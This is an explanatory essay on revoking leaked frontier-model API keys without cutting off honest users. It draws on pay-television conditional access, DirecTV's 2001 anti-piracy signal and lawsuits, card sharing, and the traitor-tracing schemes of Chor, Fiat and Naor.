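# Cutting Off Leaked Frontier-Model API Keys While Keeping Honest Users Online: Pay-Television Conditional Access as a Model

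## How a provider cuts off one user: decryption keys and API keys

An API (application programming interface) key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request to an online service so the service can identify and bill the account. Companies that run frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day, issue these keys to customers who build the models into their own software. Keys leak when a programmer pastes one into public code or an intruder copies one from a company's server, and a stranger can then use the model at the customer's expense. The provider can switch off a leaked key within seconds, but any honest users who depend on it lose access at the same moment as the thief.

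Pay television has long dealt with a similar problem. An operator gives each subscriber or device a personal decryption key, which may be a single key or a set of keys. If a pirate copies and sells one, the operator can revoke it without interrupting service for other subscribers. Revoking a credential means making it stop working, where a credential is any secret that proves a right of access, such as a decryption key, an API key or a login session. How far an AI provider can cut off one user in the same way depends on how each service delivers what it sells.

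### One signal, many receivers

A broadcaster sends the same signal to every home in range. It uses a conditional access system, made up of encryption, smart cards and messages, so that only paying subscribers can watch. *Functional model of a conditional access system* (EBU Project Group B/CA, 1995) describes the usual design for European broadcasters. The transmitter scrambles picture and sound with a short-lived key called the control word, which is the same for every viewer at a given moment. In the systems of that time, the control word was typically 60 bits long and changed every two to ten seconds. The broadcaster encrypts the control word and sends it with the programme, and a security module in the subscriber's receiver, usually a smart card, decrypts it.

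The receiver in the subscriber's home grants or refuses access. Under the ITU's *Conditional-access systems for digital broadcasting* (2017), a recommendation from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, the receiver checks the conditions of access, such as whether today's date falls within the subscription, and releases the descrambling key only if they are met.

The decoder does not need to send anything back to the operator. The operator keeps a database of subscribers, their decoders' serial numbers and the services they have bought, but a one-way signal gives it no record of who is watching, so it cannot tell from the transmitter that a pirate decoder is running on a subscriber's keys. EBU Project Group B/CA discussed an exception, in which a telephone line from the decoder to the operator carries orders for single programmes and a record of what the household watched. However,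 not every home had a telephone near the television, and a pirate would be unlikely to connect a decoder to one.

A pay-television signal reaches everyone, so the operator needs cryptography to exclude any user. *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers*, by Naor, Naor and Lotspiech, defines the requirement. The operator must send all users a single message that every user can decrypt except those whose access it wants to end, even if the excluded users pool all their secrets. Methods that achieve this are called broadcast encryption. Finding out whose keys a pirate is using is a separate task, called traitor tracing, which also needs cryptography. *Tracing traitors*, by Chor, Fiat, Naor and Pinkas, starts from a pirate decoder that somebody has found and traces its keys to their source.

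### A key with every request

An AI provider runs the model on its own computers and produces each answer for one request, rather than broadcasting a signal to everyone. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of software that repackages free access to language models, describes a typical request. The user's program sends a prompt with a credential, which is a login session in a chat application or an API key for developers. The server validates the credential, identifies the account behind it, and checks that account's permissions and remaining quota. It runs the model only after these checks, then returns the answer and records the usage against the account.

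To refuse a user, the provider therefore changes what its server finds when it looks up the key. An administrator using Anthropic's *Admin API* does this by setting the key's status to "inactive". According to OpenAI's *API Overview*, revoking a key takes effect within a few seconds, whereas most other changes that affect authentication take up to 15 minutes to spread and sometimes longer. The next request under the revoked key gets an error message. The provider doesn't have to send the thief's computer a message that the thief could block.

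The organization account is the top-level billing account that contains a customer's projects, users and keys. Projects, which Anthropic calls workspaces, separate one team from another or a test system from a live product. By default, an organization can create up to 2,000 projects at OpenAI, according to OpenAI's *Managing projects in the API platform*, and 100 at Anthropic. Each can have its own keys, members, rate limits and spending limit. Anthropic's *Workspaces* specifies that every request runs in exactly one workspace, and the response includes identifiers for the request, the workspace and the organization.

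Below the project, it matters whom a key stands for. Anthropic's *Authentication* lists three kinds:

- A personal key acts as one user, with that user's permissions.
- A service account key acts as a non-human identity that an administrator has set up for a shared or automated job.
- A workspace key, an older type that Anthropic now discourages, acts as no one and belongs only to its workspace.

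When an employee leaves the organization, their personal keys stop working. Service account keys and workspace keys keep working, even if that employee created them. Anthropic warns customers not to share personal keys, since a whole team can lose access when one colleague leaves, and recommends service accounts for shared work. The administrator's record of each key lists the user or service account the key acts as, and this field is empty for workspace keys.

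### Why a stolen key works

An API key is a bearer credential, which means it works for whoever holds it. The term comes from internet standards. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that every holder can use in the same ways, without proving control of a separate cryptographic key. The customer's program includes a line in its request with the word "Authorization", the word "Bearer" and the key. A thief can get the same service by sending that line.

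When this happens, the system is working correctly, because the server is accepting a valid key. Broadcasters try to make the equivalent theft hard by storing the secret in a tamper-resistant card, which the operator can also tie to a single decoder. An API key is plain text, and copying it leaves the original in place, so the owner won't find anything missing.

Customers can limit the damage from a leaked key in advance. Anthropic lets them choose a lifetime when they create a key, with presets from three hours to 30 days, or no expiry for keys that they store securely and replace themselves. They can also restrict a key to listed network addresses. Even with both measures, anyone who has the key can use it from a listed address until it expires.

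### Four steps after a leak

Pay-television operators and model providers both need to detect a leak, trace it to a credential, switch that credential off, and then restore service to the honest users who depended on it.

In both cases, people discover a leaked key through evidence outside the cryptography. A television operator learns that pirate decoders are on sale. An AI customer sees a bill it cannot explain, or somebody finds the key in public code.

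An AI provider can trace a leaked key much more easily than a television operator can. Its server must look up the key to answer a request, so it can log which key made which request, and it has no pirate device to analyse. This advantage shrinks if the provider first learns of the leak from a website offering cheap access. It must then find out which keys the seller is using, which puts it closer to the position of a television operator with a pirate decoder to analyse. Finding out how the key leaked is a separate problem. OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform* offers customers a permanent record of administrative events, such as the creation and deletion of keys, changes to user accounts, and failed logins. That record may help an investigator find an intruder in the account, but it will not show that an employee pasted a key into a public file.

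Television researchers usually treat tracing keys and switching them off as a pair. *Protecting Cryptographic Keys* uses the phrase "trace and revoke" for schemes that detect the keys in a pirate box and then prevent those keys from decrypting future content. An AI provider can trace an API key by searching its logs and revoke it by changing a database entry.

Restoring honest users is harder for the AI provider than for the broadcaster. If the broadcaster gives each subscriber a separate key, revoking one means at most one household needs a new card, but revoking a single API key may cut off an entire company. Anthropic lets customers reverse a "disable" but not a "delete", and nobody can revive an expired key. Re-enabling a key is the right remedy for a false positive, meaning an honest user or credential wrongly flagged as leaked or abusive. After a real leak, re-enabling the key would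 let the thief back in, so the honest users need a new one.

Anthropic instructs customers moving off its older workspace keys to create a new key, install it wherever their software reads the old one, confirm that requests succeed, and only then delete the old key. This order avoids interruption, but in a leak it would let the thief keep using the old key until the last step. Deleting the old key first cuts off the thief at once, but it also cuts off the customer's own software until someone installs the replacement.

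### Which key, and which person

A provider can tell from a log entry which key was used for a request, which organization the key belongs to, and when the request was made, but not whether the person who sent it had any right to use the key.

Several people often share one key with its owner's permission. A team of engineers may share a service account, as Anthropic recommends. A company may run an application for thousands of its own customers and send all their questions to the AI provider under the company's key. Anthropic tells developers to build web applications this way, with the key on the company's server, because any visitor to a web page can read a key placed in the page's code. Relays are services that forward customers' AI requests to a provider under credentials the relay holds. Some are legitimate businesses, and others break the provider's terms. Hou and colleagues note that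 a relay may run its own customer logins, usage limits and charges, and that repackaging free access in this way can obscure which clients are using it. Their study leaves out relays that use only paid subscriptions or developer API keys, but those relays present the provider with the same difficulty, because the list of end users is in the relay's records.

To the provider, all of these look like varied requests arriving under one valid key, and so does a theft. Unusual addresses, hours or volumes of traffic may justify suspicion, but a customer who opens an office abroad or launches a popular product will produce them too. Knowing whom the customer has permitted to use the key would settle the question, but if anyone knows that, it is the customer.

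EBU Project Group B/CA asked whether a pay-television subscription should cover one decoder, every decoder in the household, or one person at any set in the house. It recommended giving each decoder its own security module and grouping the records for billing. Under that rule, a personal decryption key that turns up in a second decoder is itself evidence of a leak, whereas using an API key on a second computer is ordinary. Pay television can therefore largely equate the key with the entitled user, but an AI provider cannot, and this limits the television model more than any difference in the encryption.

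### How much to switch off

An AI provider or its customer can cut off access at five levels. A wider cut requires less knowledge of where the thief is, but it also blocks more honest users.

| Level | What happens | Who loses access | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The server refuses one call | The sender, for that call | Send a request that meets the rules |
| Session | A login ends or a short-lived token expires | One sign-in, device or running program | Sign in again or obtain a new token |
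| Key | An administrator disables or deletes the key | Every person and program using it | Re-enable a disabled key, or install a new one |
| Project | An administrator archives the project | Everyone whose access runs through that project | A new project with new keys |
| Organization | The provider suspends the account, or a spending limit stops its requests | All projects and users in the organization | The provider lifts the suspension, or the customer raises the limit |

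A provider can block a thief and still serve the owner under the same key by refusing individual requests, if something in the requests distinguishes the two. A list of permitted network addresses works if the thief connects from an address that isn't on it.

Ending a session is almost as narrow, but it keeps a thief out only if the thief cannot start another. Anthropic issues tokens that expire after one hour to iPhone and Mac apps that prove they are genuine, and it offers short-lived tokens to programs running on cloud platforms. It cautions that a long-lived secret used to obtain these tokens can undermine their protection, because whoever holds the secret can keep getting new ones.

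Disabling an API key is the closest equivalent to disabling a smart card. The number of people it affects depends on how the customer distributed the key, and the provider may not know that number.

Archiving a project, or a workspace at Anthropic, is drastic and permanent at both companies. At Anthropic, it also archives every key created for that workspace. According to Anthropic's *Create and manage Workspaces in the Claude Console*, customers cannot move keys between workspaces, so all the affected software needs new ones. A key that its owner did not tie to one workspace can still work in others, which keeps some honest users online but also leaves the thief with access if that key is the leaked one.

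A whole organization can lose service without anyone deciding to cut it off. OpenAI lets customers set a hard monthly spending limit for the organization, and API requests fail once spending reaches it. A thief's spending counts towards this limit, so one leaked key can use up the budget and stop projects that never used the key. If each project also has a hard limit, set well below the organization's, the project with the leaked key runs out first.

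## Pay-television smart cards: switching off one subscriber

To switch off one smart card, a television operator has to use the same broadcast that reaches every other card. How the operator layers its keys determines how many messages this takes and whether the card can ignore them.

### Three layers of keys

Every receiver needs the channel's new control word each time the word changes, but encrypting it separately for each card is impractical. With a million subscribers and a 60-bit word that changes every ten seconds, a single channel would need six million bits per second for the control words alone. Operators therefore encrypt the control word under a service key, which all the channel's subscribers share and which often lasts about a month.

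The keys reach the viewer in three steps:

1. The transmitter encrypts the control word under the service key and broadcasts it in an entitlement control message, along with the conditions for watching the programme. One message serves the whole audience.
2. The operator encrypts the service key under a key that a particular card already holds, and sends it in an entitlement management message addressed to that card.
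3. The receiver passes both messages to the card. The card recovers the service key from the management message and stores it, then uses it to open the control messages. If the subscriber meets the conditions, the card gives the control word to the receiver.

*Encipherment and Conditional Access* (Guillou and Giachetti, 1994) describes this arrangement in Eurocrypt, which about a million receivers in Europe used at the time. Each card has a unique address, and the operator computes the card's key by encrypting that address under a master key. Cards also belong to groups that share a key, so the operator can reach a whole group with one management message. It can send another type of message to every card in the system. Each message ends with a cryptographic checksum that random bytes would match about once in 2⁶⁴ attempts, which stops a pirate from authorising a card with made-up messages.

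The French channel Canal-Plus did not use over-the-air messages in its older system, which had about 3.5 million subscribers. Instead, it mailed each subscriber a code every month, and the subscriber typed it into the decoder, which converted it into the control word. The company could cut someone off by not mailing the next code. However, the control word was only 16 bits long and stayed the same all month, so a pirate had to try at most 65,536 values.

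### Ordering the card to stop

An operator that manages cards over the air can end one subscription by sending the card a command to stop, or by changing the service key and withholding the new one from that subscriber. Guillou and Giachetti prefer the command. They argue that if a subscriber's right to watch depends only on having the key, removing one person means replacing everyone's key, which they call "totalitarianism" in the management of the system. If the card also stores conditions on the key's use, such as a subscription period, the operator can change those conditions on one card without affecting other subscribers.

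An operator can switch off one subscriber with a single message, however large the audience. Anderson (2020), in *Copyright and DRM*, explains that operators in the 1990s relied mostly on these stop messages because they could send only about ten messages a second. At that rate, sending five million subscribers separate permission to watch would take almost six days (Anderson says more than a week), whereas stop messages have to go only to the people who have left.

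The operator repeats the order because the receiver may be unplugged or tuned to another broadcaster when it is sent. In the *Functional model of a conditional access system*, an order to disable a card can stay in the queue indefinitely, while messages granting permissions are removed after about a month. As the queue grows, each message is sent less often. Expiry dates help with cards that miss their orders. In *Smartcard for use with a receiver of encrypted broadcast signals, and receiver* (Maillard and Benardeau, 2002), a card's rights run to the end of the following month and then lapse unless the operator renews them.

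All of this works only if the card receives commands and carries them out. Anderson describes programs called blockers, which discarded any message addressed to the user's own card, so that a subscriber could cancel and keep watching. Kuhn's *Attacks on Pay-TV Access Control Systems* shows a hardware blocker for a card issued by BSkyB, the British satellite broadcaster. Other pirates used no card. Someone who had bought a second-hand computer recovered a deleted copy of one operator's subscriber management system from its disk, including the master keys. Enthusiasts then wrote software that imitated a subscriber's card but ignored the command to switch off.

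### Withholding the new key

Changing the service key works even if the card ignores the operator's commands. The operator chooses a new key, sends it to every card except the one it wants to exclude, and starts encrypting control words with the new key. The excluded card cannot decrypt them, whatever software it runs.

The work in cutting off one subscriber lies in sending a new service key to everyone else. Suppose an operator has 1,024,000 subscribers. If it has to address each card separately, removing one subscriber takes 1,023,999 messages. If it has divided its subscribers into 4,000 groups of 256, each with a shared group key, it can send the new service key to each of the 3,999 groups that do not contain the excluded card with one message. The excluded card has the remaining group's key, so the operator sends individual messages to the other 255 members of that group. The total is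 4,254 messages, about 240 times fewer.

| How the operator removes one subscriber in 1,024,000 | Messages | Time to send each once, at ten a second | Works against an altered card? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order the card to stop | 1 | A tenth of a second | No |
| Send a new key to each remaining card | 1,023,999 | About 28 hours | Yes |
| Send a new key through groups of 256 | 4,254 | About 7 minutes | Yes |

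The 255 individual messages should also carry a new group key. Otherwise the excluded card could decrypt the next message to its old group and recover the service key.

Grouping saves less as the operator excludes more people. If it removes 4,000 subscribers at once, one from each group, it cannot use any of the group keys and has to send 1,020,000 individual messages, although this excludes only one subscriber in 256. Arranging the keys in a tree is far more efficient. Anderson calculates that Eurocrypt's tree could change the key for ten million customers in fewer than fifty messages.

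Maillard and Benardeau also use groups of 256, but their scheme sends less data and is less secure. Their monthly renewal message contains the new keys and a map with one bit for each subscriber in the group, set to one to renew the subscriber's rights or zero to let them lapse. The operator can renew or drop any combination of subscribers with one message per group, or 4,000 messages in the example above. But even cards marked zero can decrypt the message, so an altered card could ignore the map and take the keys. The map is therefore another order that works only if the card obeys it. *Method to manage members of at least one group of decoders* (2011), a later patent application, instead encrypts the new group key so that revoked decoders cannot read it.

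Even a perfect key change excludes only the cards the operator has decided to exclude. Guillou and Giachetti point out that a pirate can clone a genuine card and keep paying the subscription on the original. The operator then sends each new key to the original in a message that every clone can also read. Changing the key more often does not shut out the clones until the operator knows which subscription they are copying.

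### DirecTV's signal against altered cards

In January 2001 the American satellite broadcaster DirecTV disabled a large number of altered smart cards without knowing who owned them. The Register's *DirecTV attacks hacked smart cards* (2001) describes the shutdown, largely from sources among the pirates. DirecTV targeted H cards, which it had shipped with receivers from late 1996 to early 1999. Pirates had learned to reprogram them to open every channel, including films and pay-per-view events.

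DirecTV could reprogram its cards and receivers over the air. It first broadcast computer programs that searched H cards for pirate code and damaged the software on any card that contained it. Pirates responded by making their altered cards read-only so the broadcasts could no longer change them. DirecTV then began sending a few bytes of data to all H cards and reprogramming the receivers to reject any card without them. Owners of read-only cards had to add the bytes by hand or make the cards writable again.

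By November 2000 DirecTV had made 63 such updates. Pirates examining the accumulated bytes realised that they formed a program and predicted that the company could use it to disable their cards permanently. On Sunday 21 January, a week before the Super Bowl, DirecTV sent the command to activate it. According to an analysis on a pirate website, the program wrote an endless loop into a part of the card's memory that accepts data only once, so nobody could erase it.

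Estimates of the damage vary widely:

- Coding Horror's *Revisiting the Black Sunday Hack* cites a later article in *Wired* that put the number of destroyed cards in the tens of thousands.
- Slashdot's *DirecTV's Secret War On Hackers* passed on an estimate of 100,000 cards, and said that 98% of the hacking community had lost the ability to steal the signal.
- Sound & Vision's *The DirecTV Empire Strikes back* reported that more than 200,000 non-paying users lost service, most of them in Canada, where DirecTV had no licence to broadcast and the altered cards were legal.
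- Next TV's *DirecTV Drops Bomb Before the Big Game* quoted a pirate website's figure of 75 to 80 percent of hacked cards.

Altered cards did not report back to DirecTV when they failed, so nobody could count the failures. DirecTV had 10 million subscribers in 2001, according to Palkovic's (2013) statement for a US House of Representatives hearing. If Sound & Vision's figure is right, the signal cut off about one pirate for every fifty paying customers.

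Neither The Register nor Next TV mentions a paying subscriber who lost service. This is weak evidence that none did, because DirecTV declined to explain what it had done and had little reason to advertise mistakes. The company had sent the 63 updates to every H card, altered or not, which put its own customers at risk. If the program had mistaken an unaltered card for an altered one, the customer would have needed a new card.

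The signal could spare honest viewers because it targeted the alteration in hacked cards and did not need to identify anyone. DirecTV's spokesman Robert Mercer told the Los Angeles Business Journal that the company could not tell whether a person was using a hacked card. DirecTV studied cards it had seized and designed signals to disable others like them.

In an earlier case, DirecTV knew exactly which cards to disable because federal agents had sold them. According to the US Department of Justice, undercover agents running a pirate-card business with DirecTV's cooperation sold 3,195 cards to dealers and 382 to individuals. DirecTV disabled all of these cards in July 1999.

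Mercer called the 2001 signal a short-term solution. Next TV's *Black Sunday Fix Is in for DBS Pirates* found dozens of websites developing and selling workarounds. The signal had reportedly not affected pirates who used a computer to imitate a card. Hacked versions of DirecTV's newer HU card were already on sale.

### Replacing every card

The operator's position is much worse when pirates extract a secret that all the cards share. In VideoCrypt, the system used by BSkyB, the card calculates each control word from the broadcast messages and a master key. Anderson writes the calculation as

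CW = MAC(K; M₁, M₂, M₃, M₄)

where M₁ to M₄ are four successive messages, K is the master key, and MAC (message authentication code) is a function whose output nobody can predict without K. Every card has to produce the same control word from the same messages, so every card contains the same K.

A pirate who extracts K from one card can make any number of pirate cards. These cards calculate correct control words without any subscriber's personal key, so the operator has no individual card to revoke. The operator could broadcast a replacement for K, but if the pirate has also extracted the secrets that protect the replacement, the pirate cards will receive it too. The operator then has to give every honest subscriber a card with new secrets and stop serving the old cards.

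Anderson puts the cost of a new card at several dollars per subscriber, at a time when subscriptions usually brought in less than $20 a month. Replacing every card would therefore cost a company with 10 million subscribers tens of millions of dollars. Operators did not want to replace their cards more than once a year, but pirates could copy a new card within months. By mid-1995, Sky was losing 5% of its revenue to pirate cards. DirecTV also went through several generations of cards. When US prosecutors charged 17 people with satellite piracy, Next TV's *Feds Indict 17 as Satellite Card Hackers* reported that hackers had broken DirecTV's P2 and P3 cards, and that the company had retired the P2 and was replacing the P3 with a P4.

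Between card replacements, operators looked for ways that pirate cards differed from genuine ones. One of their more effective methods was to broadcast instructions that the card had to run as part of calculating the control word. If a pirate card differed even slightly, for example in its timing, it produced the wrong answer and the picture stayed scrambled. Kuhn found that such tricks worked for only a few days.

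A card swap affects every honest subscriber, and anyone who fails to insert the new card in time loses service. The *Functional model of a conditional access system* suggests ways to smooth the change. A card can store the old and new decryption methods, a date for switching between them, and a later "drop dead" date after which the card stops working. The operator can change these dates over the air if replacement cards are late.

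The expense of recovery is also why operators put the secrets in a card. A replaceable card lets an operator restore security after an attack without replacing the whole playback system, according to the US patent *Method and apparatus for preventing piracy of digital content*. This reason has weakened as receivers have become cheaper. Set-top boxes now cost a few dollars, according to Anderson, so manufacturers often solder the card's chip to the circuit board and operators replace the whole box after a hack.

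Kuhn concludes that smart cards are unsuitable for holding system-wide secrets, and proposes giving each card a different selection of keys. The operator creates 300 keys, arranged in ten rows of 30, and each card receives one key from each row. The operator delivers a new session key using only keys that pirates have not extracted. A genuine card needs replacing only if pirates have extracted all ten of its keys.

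If pirates open 20 cards, the chance that they have a given key is 1 − (29/30)²⁰, or about 49%. The chance that they have all ten keys in another card is that figure raised to the tenth power, or about 0.08%. With 1,024,000 subscribers, the operator would have to replace fewer than 900 cards.

### Card sharing

Card sharing lets pirates watch without extracting the secrets stored in a card. A paying subscriber puts a genuine card in a receiver or computer, which feeds it the broadcast messages as usual. The card returns the control word, while its personal key stays on the chip. Software then sends the control word over the internet to other people's receivers, which use it to unscramble the same channel.

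Sharing control words live needs very little capacity. Kuhn gives the rate for VideoCrypt as 60 bits every 2.5 seconds, or 24 bits per second for each viewer. A thousand viewers would need 24,000 bits per second plus network overhead, and a modest home connection can carry that. When Kuhn was writing, live sharing was only a proposal, but sharing after the broadcast was common. A card owner recorded the control words for one programme, such as an episode of *Star Trek*, and posted them on a web page. Other people taped the scrambled broadcast and played it back with the downloaded control words.

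Live sharing spread with broadband and with "open" satellite receivers, whose owners could install their own software. *Countermeasures for Attacks on Satellite TV Cards using Open Receivers* (Francis, Sirett and colleagues, 2005) described it as an emerging attack, and *Inhibiting Card Sharing Attacks* (Tunstall and colleagues, 2006) called it widely deployed. Some viewers pooled their subscriptions so that each could watch every channel any of them had paid for. Commercial operators connected several valid cards to a server and charged for access, much as some AI relays now resell requests made with a pool of stolen keys.

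An operator could stop a shared card with an ordinary order if it knew the card's address. But all viewers of a channel use the same control word, so an investigator who buys access to a sharing service cannot tell from the control words which subscribed card supplied them. The server's internet address may still lead to a person, and British prosecutors brought their first case against a seller of card sharing in 2009.

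Kuhn warned card owners that a published log of control words could contain a signal hidden by the operator to identify their card. He advised them to use a "voter" program, which presumably compares logs from several cards and keeps the values that appear in most of them.

One defence is to bind each card to a receiver. In Maillard and Benardeau's design, the card stores a list of the receivers it may work with, and a receiver decrypts only if its own identifier is on the list. This stops a subscriber from lending a card to a neighbour with a standard receiver, but an open receiver can run software that skips the check. The check also creates work for honest customers, who need the operator to authorise a replacement receiver before their old card will work in it.

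A stronger version encrypts the control word between the card and its receiver, so software that intercepts it there captures only data that no other receiver can use. The pirate then has to extract the control word from the receiver. Some manufacturers have replaced the separate card with keys stored inside the receiver's main chip. TV Technology's *Cardless security brings battleground inside the chip* predicts that this will reduce control-word sharing, but that pirates will start redistributing the unscrambled picture instead. A legitimate subscriber can do that with any receiver, and no conditional access system can prevent it. Operators would have to rely on watermarks hidden in the picture to find the source.

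Operators can also change the control word more often. A viewer whose copy arrives late loses the picture until the next word arrives. Frequent changes therefore make a slow or overloaded sharing service unpleasant to use, but they do little against a fast one. In Kuhn's example, changing the word every second would raise the load from 24 to 60 bits per second for each viewer.

Francis and colleagues propose that the card itself limit how it is used. A card that serves many people watching different channels receives more requests than one household would make, and could refuse them. But if everyone is watching the same football match, the server needs to request each control word from the card only once, however many people it serves, so the card's workload looks like a single viewer's.

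### Suing the buyers of equipment

An operator needs a pirate viewer's name to take them to court, and neither a captured control word nor a destroyed card provides it. Anderson describes how one cable station collected names by broadcasting an offer of a free T-shirt and hiding the telephone number from legitimate viewers, so everyone who called had been watching through a pirate decoder.

DirecTV used much less direct evidence. It took legal action against companies that sold equipment for making pirate cards, and obtained their customer lists. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, said in its statement *Satellite TV Giant Will No Longer Prosecute Users for Mere Possession* that DirecTV sent more than 170,000 letters demanding payment and eventually filed more than 24,000 federal lawsuits.

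The typical demand was for $3,500, which Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *No claim?* (2004) compared with roughly three years of DirecTV service at $85 a month. For many recipients, paying would have been cheaper than hiring a lawyer, whether or not they had done anything wrong.

A sales record identified who had bought a smart-card programming device, but not what they had done with it. According to Techdirt's *DirecTV Dragnet Snares Innocent Techies* (2003), DirecTV reasoned that the websites clearly catered to people who wanted to steal its signal, so anyone who ordered from them must be guilty. But computer security researchers and hobbyists also use these devices. Pinsent Masons' *DirecTV fishes for pirates catches innocents* mentions a programmer who received a threat after working on security for an art installation.

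DirecTV could have caught some of the mistakes by checking further. In the East Bay Express article *There's No Such Thing as Free HBO*, EFF lawyer Jason Schultz says that the company sued people without satellite dishes, subscribers to rival services, and some of its own paying customers. Poulsen (2004) reports in *Former anti-piracy 'bag man' turns on DirecTV* that John Fisher, a former police officer who had worked on the campaign, sued the company for wrongful discharge. Fisher alleged that he had resigned rather than continue to pursue equipment buyers.

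Nobody knows how many of the 170,000 recipients were innocent. EFF and a legal clinic at Stanford University heard from hundreds of worried buyers, but innocent people who paid or ignored the letter would not appear in that count, and some callers may have been pirates. The campaign shows that television's advantage in matching keys to subscribers did not extend to its search for pirates. The January 2001 signal had acted on altered cards without identifying their owners, whereas in the lawsuits DirecTV knew who owned the equipment but often had no evidence that an altered card existed.

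In August 2003, EFF and the Stanford clinic set up a website to help people defend themselves and began talks with DirecTV, which eventually agreed to stop suing or threatening people merely for buying smart-card readers, writers and general-purpose programmers. It also agreed to rewrite its letters to explain how innocent recipients could get their cases dropped, investigate every substantive claim of innocence, and dismiss cases where the buyer provided enough evidence.

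The accused still had to show that they had not stolen the signal. Somebody without a satellite dish could do so fairly easily, but it would be harder for a paying DirecTV customer who had a dish and receiver. DirecTV also kept the right to investigate buyers of more specialised devices, such as "unloopers", which pirates used to revive cards that a signal had trapped in a loop. A later appeals court ruling, described in EFF's *Court Blocks DirecTV's Heavy-Handed Legal Tactics*, further limited the claims the company could bring against people who had bought or experimented with the equipment.

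## Personal keys that reveal who leaked them: the 1994 traitor-tracing proposal

DirecTV's sales records showed who had bought card equipment, but not who had supplied the keys in a pirate decoder. The decoder would be better evidence if its keys identified their source. In 1994 the cryptographers Benny Chor, Amos Fiat and Moni Naor proposed a way to do this in *Tracing traitors*, which introduced traitor tracing. A "traitor" in this literature is a subscriber whose keys end up in a pirate decoder.

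A channel's subscribers all share one service key, so a leaked copy does not show who leaked it. Giving each subscriber a separate key would identify the leaker, but a broadcaster with a million subscribers would then have to send a million ciphertexts (encrypted messages) for every session key, the key that unlocks one stretch of the programme.

Chor, Fiat and Naor's solution is to give each subscriber a unique combination of keys from a common pool. Many subscribers share each key, which keeps the number of ciphertexts down.

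### Eight subscribers and three pairs of keys

Chen (2000), in *A Survey on Traitor Tracing Schemes*, describes a simple version that works against a single leaker. Suppose an operator has eight subscribers, numbered in binary from 000 to 111. It creates three pairs of keys and labels the keys in each pair 0 and 1. Each digit of a subscriber's number selects one key from the corresponding pair, so subscriber 011 gets key 0 from the first pair and key 1 from the second and third.

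To send a stretch of the programme, the operator takes these steps:

1. It picks a random session key S and encrypts the programme with it.
2. It splits S into three shares so that S = S₁ ⊕ S₂ ⊕ S₃. The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree.
3. It encrypts S₁ under both keys in the first pair, S₂ under both keys in the second, and S₃ under both keys in the third.
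4. It broadcasts these six ciphertexts with the encrypted programme.

If S is 1011, for example, the operator might choose 0110 and 1100 at random as the first two shares, which makes the third 0001. Every subscriber has one key from each pair and so can decrypt all three shares and combine them. Someone missing even one share learns nothing about S, because every value of S is still equally likely. A working pirate decoder must therefore contain at least one key from every pair.

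If subscriber 011 alone leaks keys, the decoder contains key 0 from the first pair and key 1 from the second and third, a combination no other subscriber has. With eight subscribers, the operator saves only two ciphertexts compared with encrypting the session key for each person, but the saving grows quickly with the audience. Twenty pairs are enough for 1,048,576 subscribers, so the operator sends 40 ciphertexts instead of more than a million.

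### Two leakers can frame a third person

This version fails if two subscribers work together. Suppose 000 and 011 pool their keys. They both have key 0 from the first pair, and between them they have both keys from each of the other pairs. They can build a decoder with key 0 from the first two pairs and key 1 from the third, which is the combination of subscriber 001, who has leaked nothing.

Counting how many of the decoder's keys each subscriber has would not help the operator, because subscriber 001 matches all three, while the two leakers match only two each. *Traitor Tracing in Content Distribution* points out that colluders can use only the keys they have between them, but that restricts them little here. Subscribers 000 and 111 together have all six keys and could frame anyone. The same is true with 20 pairs and a million subscribers, if the two colluders' numbers differ in every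 digit.

Framing becomes harder when each row of keys offers more choices. Chen gives an example with nine subscribers and four rows of three keys, labelled 0, 1 and 2. Each subscriber gets one key from each row, such as 0000, 2110 or 1102, in combinations chosen so that any two subscribers share exactly one key.

Any two colluders therefore have the same key in one row and different keys in the other three. Their decoder needs a key from each of those three rows, so one colluder must supply at least two of them. With the shared key, that colluder matches at least three of the decoder's four keys. An innocent subscriber shares only one key with each colluder and can match at most two, so the subscriber with the most matches is always a colluder.

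With so few subscribers the arrangement is uneconomic, since it takes 12 ciphertexts to reach nine people.

### The counting argument for k colluders

Chor, Fiat and Naor's general scheme uses the same method for a larger audience. The operator chooses k, the largest number of colluders it wants to withstand, and creates ℓ rows of 2k² keys. It gives each subscriber one randomly chosen key from each row. It splits each session key into ℓ shares, one per row, and encrypts each share under every key in its row. When it captures a decoder, it finds one key from each row and accuses the subscriber who has the most of them.

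Chen's proof that this can work compares how many matches a leaker and an innocent person would have.

The decoder contains ℓ keys from at most k subscribers, so at least one of them supplied ℓ/k or more. An innocent subscriber's key in each row is chosen at random from 2k² keys. The colluders have at most k of those keys, so the chance that they have the innocent subscriber's key is at most k/(2k²), or 1/(2k). Over all ℓ rows, an innocent subscriber should match at most ℓ/(2k) of the decoder's keys on average, half the number needed to come under suspicion.

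An unlucky person might still match twice the average. The Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how far a sum of independent random events strays from its average, puts the chance of this below 2^(−ℓ/4k) for one innocent person and one group of colluders. If there are n subscribers, there are at most n^(k+1) ways to choose the group and the innocent person. Setting

ℓ = 4k(k + 1) log₂ n

makes the total chance of failure less than one. At least one assignment of keys must therefore exist in which no group of k colluders can frame anybody.

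The proof does not identify that assignment, but an operator can generate one at random and check it. By another of Chen's results, an assignment works if every two subscribers share fewer than ℓ/k² keys. Together, k colluders then hold fewer than ℓ/k of any innocent subscriber's keys, while at least one colluder shares ℓ/k or more keys with the decoder.

For 1,048,576 subscribers and two colluders, the formula gives 480 rows of eight keys. One of the colluders must match at least 240 of the decoder's keys, while an innocent subscriber should match no more than 120 on average. The chance that a random assignment of keys lets any pair of colluders frame an innocent subscriber is below one half, and adding 80 rows reduces it to less than one in 2,000. Monitoring an API key for unusual activity gives no comparable limit on false positives, because honest customers' behaviour, unlike these keys,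 is not assigned at random.

### The cost of resisting collusion

The scheme becomes expensive as k increases. These figures follow from Chen's formulas for an audience of 1,048,576:

| Colluders the scheme withstands | Keys for each subscriber | Ciphertexts for each session key |
|---|---|---|
| 1, using pairs of keys | 20 | 40 |
| 2 | 480 | 3,840 |
| 5 | 2,400 | 120,000 |
| 10 | 8,800 | 1,760,000 |
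| Any number, using a separate key for each subscriber | 1 | 1,048,576 |

With ten colluders, the basic scheme needs more ciphertexts than encrypting the session key separately for every subscriber. The number of ciphertexts grows roughly with the fourth power of the number of colluders, so doubling the colluders multiplies the ciphertexts by about 16.

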